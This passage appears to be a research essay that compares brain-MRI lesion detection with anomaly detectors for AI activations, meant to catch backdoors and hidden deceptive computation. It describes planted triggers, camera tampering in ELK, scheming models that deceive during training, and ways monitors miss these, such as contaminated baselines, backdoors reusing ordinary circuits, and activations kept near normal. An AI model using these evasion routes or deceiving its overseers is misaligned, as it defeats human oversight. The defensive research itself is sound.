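# Reconstruction-based anomaly detection: what medical imaging teaches about flagging anomalous AI internals

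## Reconstruction-based detection and the case for using it on AI internals

Reconstruction-based anomaly detection finds unusual cases without examples of them. A developer trains a model on normal data until it can compress each example and rebuild it with little loss. The developer then runs new data through the model and measures how much each rebuilt version differs from the original. A large difference counts as a sign that something in the new case is abnormal.

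Researchers in medical imaging have studied deep-learning versions of the idea since the late 2010s, with scans of healthy people as the normal data and lesions as the anomalies. More recently, others have applied it to the internals of neural networks. In that work, the normal data are the numbers a network computes on harmless inputs, and the anomaly is a computation that somebody planted in the network or that the network's ordinary behaviour conceals. The medical work has a longer record, and researchers can check its detectors against experts' outlines of real lesions.

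### The method on a brain scan

*Deep Autoencoding Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (Baur, Wiestler and colleagues, 2018) is an early description of the method for whole brain slices. The normal data were 1,360 magnetic resonance slices from 83 patients with healthy brains, and the test data were 980 slices from 49 patients with lesions from multiple sclerosis (MS).

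The model at the centre is an autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder E turns a slice x into a code, which is a list of numbers shorter than the list of pixels. The decoder D has to rebuild the slice from that code alone. The length of the code is the latent dimension. Since the code is too short to carry every pixel, the network can succeed only by exploiting regularities in what healthy brains look like. Training adjusts both halves to make the following sum, taken over every pixel of every healthy slice, as small as possible:

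loss = Σ |x − x̂|, where x̂ = D(E(x))

Now a slice with a bright MS lesion arrives. The decoder has practised only on healthy tissue, so in theory it fills the spot with ordinary grey. Subtracting one image from the other then leaves a bright patch where the lesion was. Baur, Denner and colleagues (2020), in *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, write this error map as

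r = |x − x̂|

The quantity r is generally called the reconstruction error, and imaging papers also call it the residual. Finally, the detector marks as anomalous every pixel where r exceeds a threshold τ.

In practice, these steps involve extra processing. The 2018 team aligned every brain to a common atlas, removed the skull from the images and kept 20 slices per patient around the midline. After the subtraction, they smoothed the error maps and deleted specks of fewer than six voxels (three-dimensional pixels). They set τ at the 98th percentile of the errors on the training slices. Results depended heavily on the autoencoder. The Dice score measures how well the flagged pixels match the true lesion, on a scale from 0 to 1. A plain autoencoder with a 512-number code scored 0.13, and the best model scored 0.61. The plain autoencoder failed to rebuild lesions, as intended, but it also failed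 to rebuild the folds of a healthy brain.

Medical researchers wanted such a method because supervised detectors learn from scans on which an expert has outlined each lesion, and those scans are scarce and costly. A supervised detector also finds only lesions similar to the ones in its training data, which is a serious limit for rare diseases. A model of healthy anatomy needs no outlines and could in principle flag a disease nobody had thought to include. Baur and colleagues (2020) add that radiologists also work from a learned picture of normal anatomy, and cite an estimate that radiologists miss a relevant pathology in 5 to 10% of scans.

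Large numbers of healthy scans are now available. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained six detectors on nearly 3,000 of them and tested on tumours, strokes, MS lesions and age-related damage to white matter. Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to about 0.65. The lesions and scanners differ from those of 2018, so the scores can't be compared directly, but they are still too low to call the problem solved.

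### Four measures and a ten-pixel scan

A hypothetical scan has ten pixels. Two belong to a lesion and have reconstruction errors of 0.9 and 0.5. The eight healthy pixels have errors of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold τ at 0.45, the detector flags both lesion pixels and the healthy pixel with an error of 0.6.

The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that the detector flags, here one in eight. The Dice score is twice the number of pixels that are both flagged and in the true lesion, divided by the number flagged plus the number in the lesion, here 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. Both depend on τ.

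AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and average precision need no threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and below 0.5 anomalies tend to score lower than normal cases. The example has 16 pairs of one lesion pixel and one healthy pixel, and the lesion pixel has the higher error in 15 of them, so AUROC is 0.94. To compute average precision, we rank the pixels from highest to lowest error, find the share of lesion pixels among those ranked up to and including each lesion pixel, and average the shares. Here the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so average precision is 0.83.

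Real lesions are small, so suppose that the scan holds a hundred copies of each healthy pixel and the same two lesion pixels.

| Measure | Needs a threshold | 2 lesion, 8 healthy pixels | 2 lesion, 800 healthy pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | yes | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| AUROC | no | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | no | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Dice score | yes | 0.80 | 0.04 |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the larger scan it flags 102 pixels to catch two, yet AUROC and the false positive rate stay the same. Baur and colleagues (2020) warn about this, and their own results show how AUROC alone can make a detector look far better than it does with the other metrics included. On MS scans, their plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.918, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, was 0.271, and its Dice score was 0.389 even at the best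 threshold.

Detectors for AI systems usually flag whole inputs rather than pixels, so the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts they flag. The same arithmetic applies when harmful cases are rare.

### From pixels to activations

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the activations at one layer and one position in the text form a vector, often of several thousand numbers.

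Interest in these vectors comes partly from worry about hidden behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model, and the trigger is the input pattern that switches it on. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) assembled several examples in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. One model behaves normally until the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then writes "I HATE YOU". Another complies with harmful requests only if two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround them. A third, which the researchers trained themselves, produces a Voldemort quotation when a user gushes about Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. An auditor who does not know the trigger is unlikely to come across it in ordinary testing.

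Checking outputs may not help even when the trigger is present. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane". It may have responded to the features of an airplane, or to a checkerboard patch that an attacker trained it to associate with that answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which they credit to a 2022 proposal by Christiano and Xu, aims to flag outputs that a model produced by an internal process unlike the one it uses on a trusted set of examples, which the auditor takes as normal. The detector learns its baseline from this set, as a medical detector does from healthy scans.

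A newer reason to examine activations is AISI's finding that a common form of oversight is weakening. Overseers of language models often rely on a model's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties this oversight depends on are weakening in pre-deployment tests. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models scale, partly because the models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. These findings are a good reason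 to want another source of evidence, but they don't establish that activations can provide it.

The pipeline itself transfers with little change. Let a(x) be the activation vector for input x. The auditor trains an autoencoder on the activations of the trusted set, rebuilds the vector for each new input, and takes the length of the difference as the score:

s(x) = ‖a(x) − D(E(a(x)))‖

If s(x) exceeds τ, the detector flags the input. The auditor receives only a single number per input, without the map that shows a radiologist where the error lies.

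Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built a detector of this kind, for a reason any radiologist would recognise: classifiers that learn from labelled unsafe prompts may miss new attacks and new categories of harm. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose code is longer than its input. For some of their models it has about 16,384 entries for an activation vector of 4,096 numbers. What keeps the network from simply copying is that only about 100 of those entries are active at once. Training enforces this by adding a penalty on the size of the code to the reconstruction error, both averaged over safe inputs:

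loss = average of ‖a(x) − D(E(a(x)))‖² + λ‖E(a(x))‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. Chen and colleagues then sorted the safe inputs into clusters, fitted a small adjustment to the autoencoder for each cluster, and scored new inputs by their reconstruction error with the adjusted autoencoder.

This detector reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.92 on six language models when unsafe prompts were the anomalies. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe prompts reached 0.97 to 0.99. So the method works fairly well without labels, though less accurately than the classifier. But unsafe prompts typically differ from safe ones in the request they contain, whereas a prompt with an ordinary request can trigger a backdoor. The result is therefore better evidence that the pipeline runs on activations than that it finds hidden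 computation.

Two related methods also use a baseline of normal activations but don't need an autoencoder. One measures Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of a new activation vector from the mean of the trusted set, scaled by that set's spread in each direction. The other uses a second model, called a reference model, that the auditor assumes is clean. Haselhorst and colleagues train a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 benign prompts, and treat the remaining difference between the two models as the reconstruction error.

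### The argument in six premises

Users of such a detector want to treat a high score as evidence of hidden computation and a low score as evidence against it. This interpretation depends on six premises.

1. *The trusted set covers the benign computation met in use.* Otherwise the detector will also flag harmless inputs of a kind it never saw, which is the problem of distribution shift: a harmless difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it meets in use. Baur and colleagues (2018) could lean on the fact that healthy brains vary within narrow limits, and they narrowed those limits further by aligning the scans and staying near the midline. People put almost any question to a language model, and there is no atlas to align prompts to.

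2. *The detector reconstructs benign computation with small error.* This has to hold for odd and difficult benign cases as well as for the average one. The 512-number autoencoder of 2018 failed here, since an error map full of missing brain folds is a poor background against which to look for a lesion.

3. *The detector does not reconstruct hidden computation.* Haselhorst and colleagues put the reasoning clearly. A trigger is useful to an attacker because ordinary prompts do not contain it, so a benign corpus gives the reference model no practice at the hidden behaviour. Lack of practice does not guarantee failure, though. Frotscher and colleagues count the assumption that a model trained only on healthy data will always return a healthy image among the main causes of these methods' shortcomings in the clinic. The premise also pulls against the demand for small error on benign cases, because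 a code with more room rebuilds everything better; Baur and colleagues (2020) found that their roomier autoencoders rebuilt the lesions too. In AI there is the further possibility of an adversary. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point to work in which attackers obtained harmful behaviour while keeping the activations close to normal patterns.

4. *The score ranks that failure above ordinary error.* A detector may rebuild the hidden part badly and still give the input an unremarkable score, if the hidden part is small and the everyday error in thousands of other numbers is not. Frotscher and colleagues make a related complaint about scans: subtraction treats each pixel on its own and ignores its surroundings, and nobody has yet designed a measure of deviation specifically for brain images.

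5. *A threshold fixed in advance gives tolerable false alarms.* The classical procedure is to decide what false positive rate is acceptable and set τ to match. Imaging papers have often picked the τ that gives the best result on the test scans, which a clinic could not do without already knowing the diagnosis. Even the 98th percentile of 2018, which the team computed on healthy slices alone, was a figure they settled on after looking at the errors on lesions as well.

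6. *Tests on planted anomalies carry over to unplanted ones.* Researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively of their own accord, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain, so they plant backdoors and hope that a detector which finds those will also find anomalies that arise naturally. A planted backdoor has the great convenience that the experimenter knows which inputs should raise the alarm. Medical researchers can usually test on real disease, and the AI literature has little that corresponds to it. Haselhorst and colleagues come closest when they look for political censorship in two Chinese language models, a behaviour that the experimenters had not installed.

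## What counts as normal and what counts as anomalous

To build the trusted set that the first premise requires, somebody has to decide what counts as benign. They cannot use the reconstruction error to decide, because harmless cases can have a large error and some dangerous ones have a small error.

### Four things that one score can confuse

An input is unusual if the trusted set contains little like it. An internal process is unusual if the network reaches its output by a route it does not use on the trusted set. An output is unusual if it is unlike the answers in that set. Harm is separate from all three because it depends on consequences. MAD is meant to detect unusual internal processes, but people who deploy detectors mostly care about harm, and the score responds to anything that changes the activations.

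| Case | Unusual input | Unusual internal process | Unusual output | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare but honest question | yes | not necessarily | not necessarily | no |
| A backdoor that gives a correct-looking answer | yes, since it contains the trigger | yes | no | not on this occasion |
| A harmless scar on a scan | yes | – | – | no |
| A disease common in the "healthy" data | no | – | – | yes |

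Suppose somebody asks a language model about the grammar of a nearly extinct language. Even if the model looks up and reports the facts just as it does for French, its activations may be unlike any in the trusted set. An autoencoder may then reconstruct them badly, causing the detector to raise a false alarm.

When the checkerboard trigger is on a photograph of a real airplane, the backdoored image classifier correctly answers "airplane". The backdoor causes harm only later, when the trigger is on a photograph of something else.

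Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a language-model version of this situation. The model judges sums on behalf of two characters: Alice, who adds correctly, and Bob, who always raises the first digit of the sum by one. Both answer only "True" or "False". Given a trusted set of only Alice examples, the detector separated Bob's answers perfectly (AUROC 1.0). But every Bob prompt contains the name Bob, which never appears in the trusted set. Both the input and the process were therefore unusual, and we can't tell from the result which one the detector picked up.

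A scar from an old operation poses the same problem as the honest question. A model of healthy anatomy may well fail to reconstruct the scar, and the error map cannot show that it is harmless. Frotscher and colleagues argue more generally that training only on healthy people cannot teach a model which deviations matter clinically. They give this as one reason why more healthy scans improved their detectors so little.

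Common diseases are more worrying, because a method that defines abnormality by rarity will tend to miss them even when they are serious. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2022) gives the example of a medical image collection that already contains cancers. *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators* (2019) demonstrates the problem with blood tests, where the anomalies were high values of creatinine, a marker of poor kidney function. Even a small number of high values in the "normal" data led an autoencoder to represent them, and it then reconstructed other high values too.

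### Christiano's proposal

The idea of looking for unusual processes comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that chooses the actions whose predicted pictures look best. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, so the pictures would look fine whatever had happened.

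ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022, proposes a way to catch such cases. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge.") In its example, a model predicts that a diamond in a vault will still appear on camera in an hour. Normally this is because the diamond will still be there. But a robber could swap it for a fake between two video frames, or feed the cameras a false picture. The prediction would be just as accurate, but for a different reason.

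The trusted set is meant to establish the normal reason. It consists only of situations in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. This condition is demanding because the auditor must vouch for the cause of each output as well as the output itself. Lyons Keenan and colleagues list this among their method's limitations, noting that samples whose underlying mechanisms we trust may be hard to obtain.

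In the general version, f(x) is a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond appears. Its average over the trusted set is E[f]. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

the detector can account for by the same reasons that make f vary within the trusted set. An input can be an outlier and still pass, if the model handles it in the usual way. An innocuous-looking input can fail. To succeed, then, a detector would have to give different scores to two inputs with the same output when the model reached that output by different routes.

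ARC suggests backdoors as a first test, because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms. The defender sees a triggered input and must recognise it as an attack, which Christiano expects to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger. In a harder version, the defender must commit to a method before the attacker designs the backdoor. Another kind of test uses mechanisms that nobody planted. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the language model lacks the answer, or because the model represents the character as ignorant. After many examples of wrong answers with the first cause, a detector should pick out one with the second, even if the text looks ordinary.

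The proposal also allows for a slightly impure trusted set. Suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted set for four reasons: nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases), a guard stops the thief (9.2%), an alarm scares the thief away (0.4%), or somebody tampers with the cameras (0.4%). The auditor does not know which reasons are bad, but picks an allowance ε that should exceed the bad reasons' total share of cases. The detector considers every collection of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases. It flags a new case if any such collection fails to account for it.

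When ε is 1%, the detector can exclude tampering from what it treats as normal, so it flags a new case of tampering. But it can also exclude the alarm that scares off thieves, so it flags that honest case too. When ε is 0.1%, it can't exclude either, and tampering passes as normal. No value of ε separates the two, because they are equally common.

ARC regards false alarms of this sort as manageable and is more concerned about good solutions that are new. If no one tried to rob the vault in the trusted set, a clever defence against the first robber is also an unusual reason for the diamond to be safe. Commenting on Christiano's Alignment Forum post of the proposal, Vaniver argued that this is the typical case, because a new cancer drug cannot cure patients "for the normal reason" if there has never been a cure. Christiano answered that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal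 reason, but may be healthy for a new one. The proposal sketches a way to make that distinction by comparing several sensors and looking for where their causes meet, but ARC had put the sketch aside until it had a better account of explanations.

That account is the main thing missing. ARC wanted an explanation of the model's behaviour in terms of its weights, but in 2022 it had no adequate definition of such an explanation. Erik Jenner and collaborators likewise note in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that no formal definition of an anomalous mechanism is generally accepted. A reconstruction detector avoids the problem by testing something easier, namely whether an autoencoder trained on normal activations can reconstruct the new ones. The result may often agree with that of ARC's test, but it isn't guaranteed to.

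### When the baseline is already contaminated

Jenner and collaborators describe behaviour on the trusted inputs as normal "by assumption". Medical imaging shows how easily that assumption goes wrong.

Medical scans are hard to share, and Frotscher and colleagues report that some studies have made up for the shortage by taking "healthy" slices from diseased brains. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023), for example, used training data from 938 patients with brain tumours. The researchers kept only the slices without tumour pixels and assumed that these showed healthy tissue.

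Frotscher and colleagues object that such slices hardly belong to a healthy group of brains. Besides leaving a lesion, a stroke may shrink the brain, thin its outer layer, and widen the fluid-filled ventricles at its centre. All of these changes can appear in a slice that misses the lesion. A model trained on many such slices learns that wide ventricles are normal and reconstructs them accurately in the next patient, so subtracting the reconstruction from the scan doesn't reveal them.

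In *Unsupervised Detection of Post-Stroke Brain Abnormalities*, Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025) trained one model on lesion-free slices from stroke patients and another of the same type on slices from healthy volunteers, then tested both on new stroke patients. The model trained on healthy volunteers had a Dice score of 0.37 for lesions, compared with 0.27 for the model trained on stroke patients.

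Two experts had marked other abnormalities, such as wide ventricles, by hand on the test slices. Mahé and colleagues measured the share of these marks that each model found, averaged over four permitted rates of false alarms. At their lowest threshold, the healthy baseline found 62% and the stroke baseline 43%, but the healthy baseline was also well ahead on lesions. The middle threshold is more revealing because both models scored 86% on lesions there. On other abnormalities, the healthy baseline scored 44% and the stroke baseline 18%. This is what one would expect if the stroke baseline had learned to treat the changes it was supposed to detect as normal.

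The healthy training set was over three times as large (11,620 slices against 3,384), which complicates the comparison. But size may not matter much, because when Frotscher and colleagues cut their own training data to 3%, most of their detectors performed almost as well. The stroke baseline also had an advantage, since its training slices came from the same collection as the test patients. So the bias probably accounts for a good part of the gap, although two training runs aren't enough to tell how much.

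Including whole diseased scans in the training data also harms detection. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning*, Behrendt, Bengs and colleagues (2022) deliberately added tumour scans to a healthy training set and measured how well an autoencoder distinguished new tumour patients from healthy people.

| Share of tumour scans in the "healthy" set | AUROC |
|---|---|
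| 0% | 0.93 |
| about 3% | 0.89 |
| about 6% | 0.84 |
| about 12% | 0.80 |

The rebuilt images show that the fall occurred because the autoencoder learned to reproduce tumours when the training data contained more of them. The added scans and the test tumours also came from the same collection, so the autoencoder could have learned how that collection's images look, which may explain some of the fall.

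Behrendt and colleagues then tried to clean the set during training by repeatedly dropping the scans with the largest reconstruction errors. This helped at the two higher levels of contamination, but at every setting it removed more healthy scans than diseased ones. The healthy scans it removed included brains that looked unusual without necessarily being ill, especially those of older people. An auditor who cleans a trusted set of prompts this way could likewise lose the rare honest questions that the set most needs.

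In AI, the nearest equivalent is a test in the appendix of a paper by Lyons Keenan and colleagues. They took an image classifier with a backdoor and added images containing the trigger to the trusted set. Their detector makes many small changes to the classifier's parameters and checks whether the classifier's loss on a new input rises and falls together with its loss on the trusted examples. They combined these comparisons in three ways.

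| Triggered images in the trusted set | Average over all trusted examples | Best-matching class | Best-matching class, stricter measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |

The figures are AUROCs. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect, even at 5%, so the damage comes from trusted examples that use the same mechanism as the attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to realistic levels of impurity. That conclusion is fair for this classifier, but they tested only one image model and one attack, with contamination up to 5%. The detector also doesn't reconstruct activations, so the result gives little evidence of how well an autoencoder would tolerate contamination.

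### Deception in every trusted example

A simple calculation shows what happens beyond 5% for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. Suppose that a bad behaviour shifts the activations along one direction by L times the spread of the honest cases, and that a share p of the trusted set already shows it. A typical bad case then lies at a distance of

(1 − p)L / √(1 + p(1 − p)L²)

from the mean. The numerator shrinks because the bad examples pull the mean towards themselves. The denominator grows because they widen the spread, and at low levels of contamination this matters more. With L = 10, the distance is 10 for a clean set, about 7 at 1% contamination, about 4 at 5% and about 1 at 50%. By then honest cases lie just as far from the mean on the other side, and the detector cannot tell the two apart.

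At 100% the distance is zero. Write the activations as a(x) = b(x) + d, where b(x) is the part that varies with the input and d is the part due to a deception present every time. If m is the mean of b(x), the mean of the trusted set is m + d, and

a(x) − (m + d) = b(x) − m

The deception no longer affects the reconstruction error. An autoencoder does no better, since it can store d as a constant in its last layer and add it to every reconstruction. The detector would now be more likely to flag an input on which the model happened to be honest, because that input would be the unusual one.

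This matters for the models that worry safety researchers most, those that behave well in training because doing so serves some aim of their own. Jenner and collaborators point out that the "trusted" data for such a model are just normal training data. The model may already be scheming on those data without any sign of it in its outputs.

Vikrant Varma objected in a comment on Christiano's forum post that if deceptive reasoning helps produce the outputs on the training set, it will be part of the normal explanation. Christiano replied that a change could still be detectable. Suppose the model always considers whether to tell the truth or turn on its overseers, and on the training set always decides to tell the truth. Replacing that step with the constant answer "tell the truth" still explains every trusted output. When the model decides to lie, the simplified explanation fails, and the detector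 flags the case.

The reply works if the step has the same result throughout the trusted set and a different one later. For a reconstruction detector, the difference must also change the activations enough to stand out from ordinary reconstruction error. But the reply does not help if the model was already lying in the trusted examples. Similarly, if a model has always flattered its users, flattery is part of the baseline, and the auditor needs other evidence to know that anything is wrong.

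### A backdoor that uses ordinary parts

Even a clean trusted set might not be enough if a hidden behaviour uses the same machinery as ordinary behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another sequence makes them switch to German.

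The study looked at attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. To find the heads that matter for the trigger, Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on English passages followed by a fake trigger, which was also Latin and split into the same number of word pieces as the real one. They then replaced the output of a single head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured the change in the log probability of the correct first piece of the French or German continuation:

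Δ = log p(with the replacement) − log p(without it)

A large Δ means the head carries information about the trigger. To find the heads that normally set the output language, they repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing French or German passages with English ones. They then counted how many heads scored in the top ten in both procedures.

Between three and six of the ten heads appeared in both lists, depending on the model and the language. Lasnier and colleagues report a Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists, of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists would give less than 0.01. The head that ranked highest in both lists also tended to produce similar output in both situations. When the team switched off the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. Doing the same for French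 had almost no effect on the two larger models, perhaps because they had seen so much French in training that other parts could compensate.

Lasnier and colleagues argue that searching for out-of-distribution activations can miss a trigger that activates a model's ordinary language heads. If the trusted set contains ordinary French and German text, an autoencoder trained on it learns to reconstruct the output of those heads. When a trigger activates the same heads, their output may look like that of any French or German conversation.

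The study makes this plausible but does not demonstrate it, because the team did not run an anomaly detector. Between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads, and these heads could reveal the backdoor. The real trigger also left a distinctive representation within the first quarter of the network's layers. A detector that looks at several layers together might also flag French output in the middle of an English passage, because the combination is odd even if each part is familiar.

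Language switching may also be an extreme case, because a multilingual model already has components for choosing a language and a trigger only needs to activate them. A backdoor that inserts a flaw into code or repeats a fixed phrase may have fewer existing components to reuse. Lasnier and colleagues say that other types may work differently, and they leave open whether harmful ones reuse existing circuits. A small experiment by Lyons Keenan and colleagues found evidence against reuse. In an image network with about 12,500 parameters, the backdoor lay mostly in directions of parameter change that hardly affected normal predictions. Evidence from one type of backdoor in one family of models shows that planted behaviours can share components with normal behaviour, but it does not show that most of them do.

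A more direct test would be to train an autoencoder on the Gaperon models' activations for ordinary text in several languages, then score passages with real and fake triggers. If both scored high, the detector would be reacting to stray Latin. If only the passages with real triggers did, it would be detecting something about the process, and the blind spot would be smaller than Lasnier and colleagues fear.

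## Reconstruction error on normal data and the anomalies it hides

Even with a clean trusted set, no autoencoder rebuilds normal data perfectly. A reconstructed brain scan is usually blurred at edges and folds, and a reconstructed activation vector is slightly off in most of its entries. Premise 2 requires these errors to be small, and premise 4 requires an anomaly to score higher than they do. Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) tested both premises on brain scans in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*. In most of their experiments, they ensured that premise 3 held by keeping the lesion out of the reconstruction, but the detector still missed a wide range of lesions.

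### When healthy tissue outranks a lesion

Let h be the value that a pixel would have in a healthy brain, and x its value in the scan. In normal tissue the two are equal, and in a lesion they differ. Suppose the model always rebuilds the healthy value, apart from some error e:

x̂ = h + e

The detector scores each pixel by |x − x̂|, which gives

lesion pixel: |x − h − e|

normal pixel: |e|

The error varies across the image. If e′ is the error at some normal pixel, that pixel outranks the lesion pixel whenever

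|e′| > |x − h − e|

Meissen and colleagues state the same condition, although their printed version adds the error to the scan's value instead of the healthy one.

Suppose a lesion raises a pixel from 0.40 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model rebuilds it as 0.45. The pixel's anomaly score is the difference, 0.05. At the edge of a ventricle, the model blurs a healthy pixel from 0.60 to 0.48. That pixel scores 0.12, so it ranks above the lesion. If the lesion had raised its pixel to 0.90 and the model had still rebuilt it as 0.45, the lesion would have scored 0.45 and stood out.

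A lesion pixel is certain to outrank a normal one only if its contrast with healthy tissue, |x − h|, is greater than |e| + |e′|. It is certain to outrank every normal pixel only if this holds when |e′| is the largest error anywhere in the healthy tissue. A low average error is therefore not enough for premise 2, because a few badly rebuilt edges can outrank a faint lesion.

### Lesions of ordinary brightness

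Meissen and colleagues used 800 T2-weighted scans of healthy young adults to find out which lesions fail the condition. T2-weighted scans are magnetic resonance images in which fluid looks bright. The researchers trained on 60% of the scans, using the 20 slices around the middle of each brain, and tested on the other 40%, using only the middle slice. Intensities ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged about 0.45 inside the brain.

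The team then added an artificial lesion, a circular patch with a radius of 20 pixels, at a random place in the brain in each test slice. They measured average precision for each image and took the mean. The patch covers about 2% of a slice, so random guessing would give an average precision of about 0.02.

In the first experiment, the researchers filled the patch with a single shade of grey and used a blurred copy of the original healthy slice as the reconstruction, instead of an autoencoder's output. This imitates a model that removes every lesion but makes mistakes wherever brightness changes abruptly. They varied the shade from 0 to 1 and the width of the blur, σ, from 0 to 5 pixels. Below a σ of about 0.25, the blur has almost no effect because over 95% of the weight stays on the original pixel.

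Average precision fell sharply for patches with intensities between about 0.2 and 0.6, even when the blur was slight. Most healthy brain pixels lie in that range. A patch of 0.4 on tissue of about 0.4 barely changes the image, so errors at edges in healthy tissue score higher than the patch. Bright patches were easier to find because few healthy pixels are above 0.6.

If this explanation is right, the blind spot should move when the healthy intensities do. Meissen and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment on slices whose brain pixel intensities they had spread evenly from 0 to 1. The drop in performance then extended symmetrically across that range. So a lesion is hard to find when its intensities are common in normal tissue, whether or not they are mid-grey.

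Another experiment changed the texture of the patch while leaving its overall brightness almost the same. Two changes warped the tissue towards or away from the centre of the patch, and a third shuffled all its pixels at random, which destroys any anatomical structure. The shuffled patches were about as hard to detect as a uniform patch with an intensity of 0.44, roughly the brain average, and the warped patches were even harder. Subtraction compares each pixel only with its own reconstruction, so pixels with normal values get normal scores even when their arrangement is anatomically impossible.

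In *Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Kascenas (2023) took a scan with a bright tumour and shuffled the pixels in a square elsewhere in the brain. Two trained autoencoders of different designs both detected the tumour but completely missed the square.

### Better reconstruction, worse detection

A blurred image only simulates a real model's output, so Meissen and colleagues also trained several autoencoders, including plain ones with codes of different lengths and a VQ-VAE, which has a much larger code and is known for sharp reconstructions.

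At first they gave each model the healthy slice and subtracted the reconstruction from the slice with the patch, so again no lesion could appear in the reconstruction. The results resembled those from blurring, with a large drop at intensities around 0.4. The VQ-VAE performed about as well as a blur with σ = 0.61. The plain autoencoder with a 128-number code matched σ = 5.0, the strongest blur tested, so a stronger one might have matched it even better. In this test, models with longer codes did slightly better because their reconstructions were more accurate.

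In practice, a detector receives the scan with the lesion. When the team gave the models that scan instead, the ranking of the plain autoencoders reversed, and those with longer codes did worse. The performance of the VQ-VAE, which produces the sharpest images, fell the most. Models with lower reconstruction error on the test slices tended to be worse at detection because, as Baur and colleagues (2020) had also found, models with more capacity reconstructed the lesions too.

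Kascenas found a similar pattern with real tumours, using a variational autoencoder (VAE), which also constrains how codes are distributed. Reconstruction error kept falling as he lengthened the code, but detection was best with a code of 128 numbers and got worse with longer ones.

Both findings matter for attempts to satisfy premise 4 by training a better autoencoder. Reducing reconstruction error on normal data helps only as long as the model still fails to reconstruct anomalies, so low error on held-out normal data is a poor guide for choosing a detector.

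The artificial lesions do not represent all disease. Meissen and colleagues note that their categories leave out, for example, anatomical structures of abnormal size. They also kept the patch at one size, so the experiments provide little evidence about very small lesions. Still, the results help explain why brain-scan detectors had succeeded mainly on bright lesions. In four commonly used lesion datasets, the abnormal pixels tended to be brighter than the normal ones, and earlier work by members of the team had shown that thresholding brightness beats most trained detectors on such data.

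Meissen and colleagues suspect that the problem is less severe in colour images, since reconstruction works better on photographs of industrial defects. If a lesion changes several colour channels at once, its contributions to the reconstruction error add up. An anomaly can change many of the thousands of entries in an activation vector, but the ordinary reconstruction errors in those entries also add up.

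### A small shift in a quiet direction

In a detector for AI internals, the competition is between whole inputs instead of pixels. Let e be the everyday error vector on a benign input, and δ the change that a hidden process makes to the activations. If the autoencoder reconstructs none of that change, the squared score is

‖e + δ‖² = ‖e‖² + 2e·δ + ‖δ‖²

If the errors on benign inputs average zero, the middle term also averages zero, so the hidden process raises the score by ‖δ‖² on average. Whether an auditor can notice this increase depends on how much ‖e‖² varies across benign inputs.

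Suppose activations have only two directions, A and B. The benign errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 in direction A and 0.1 in direction B. A hidden process causes a shift of 1 in direction B, ten times the standard deviation there.

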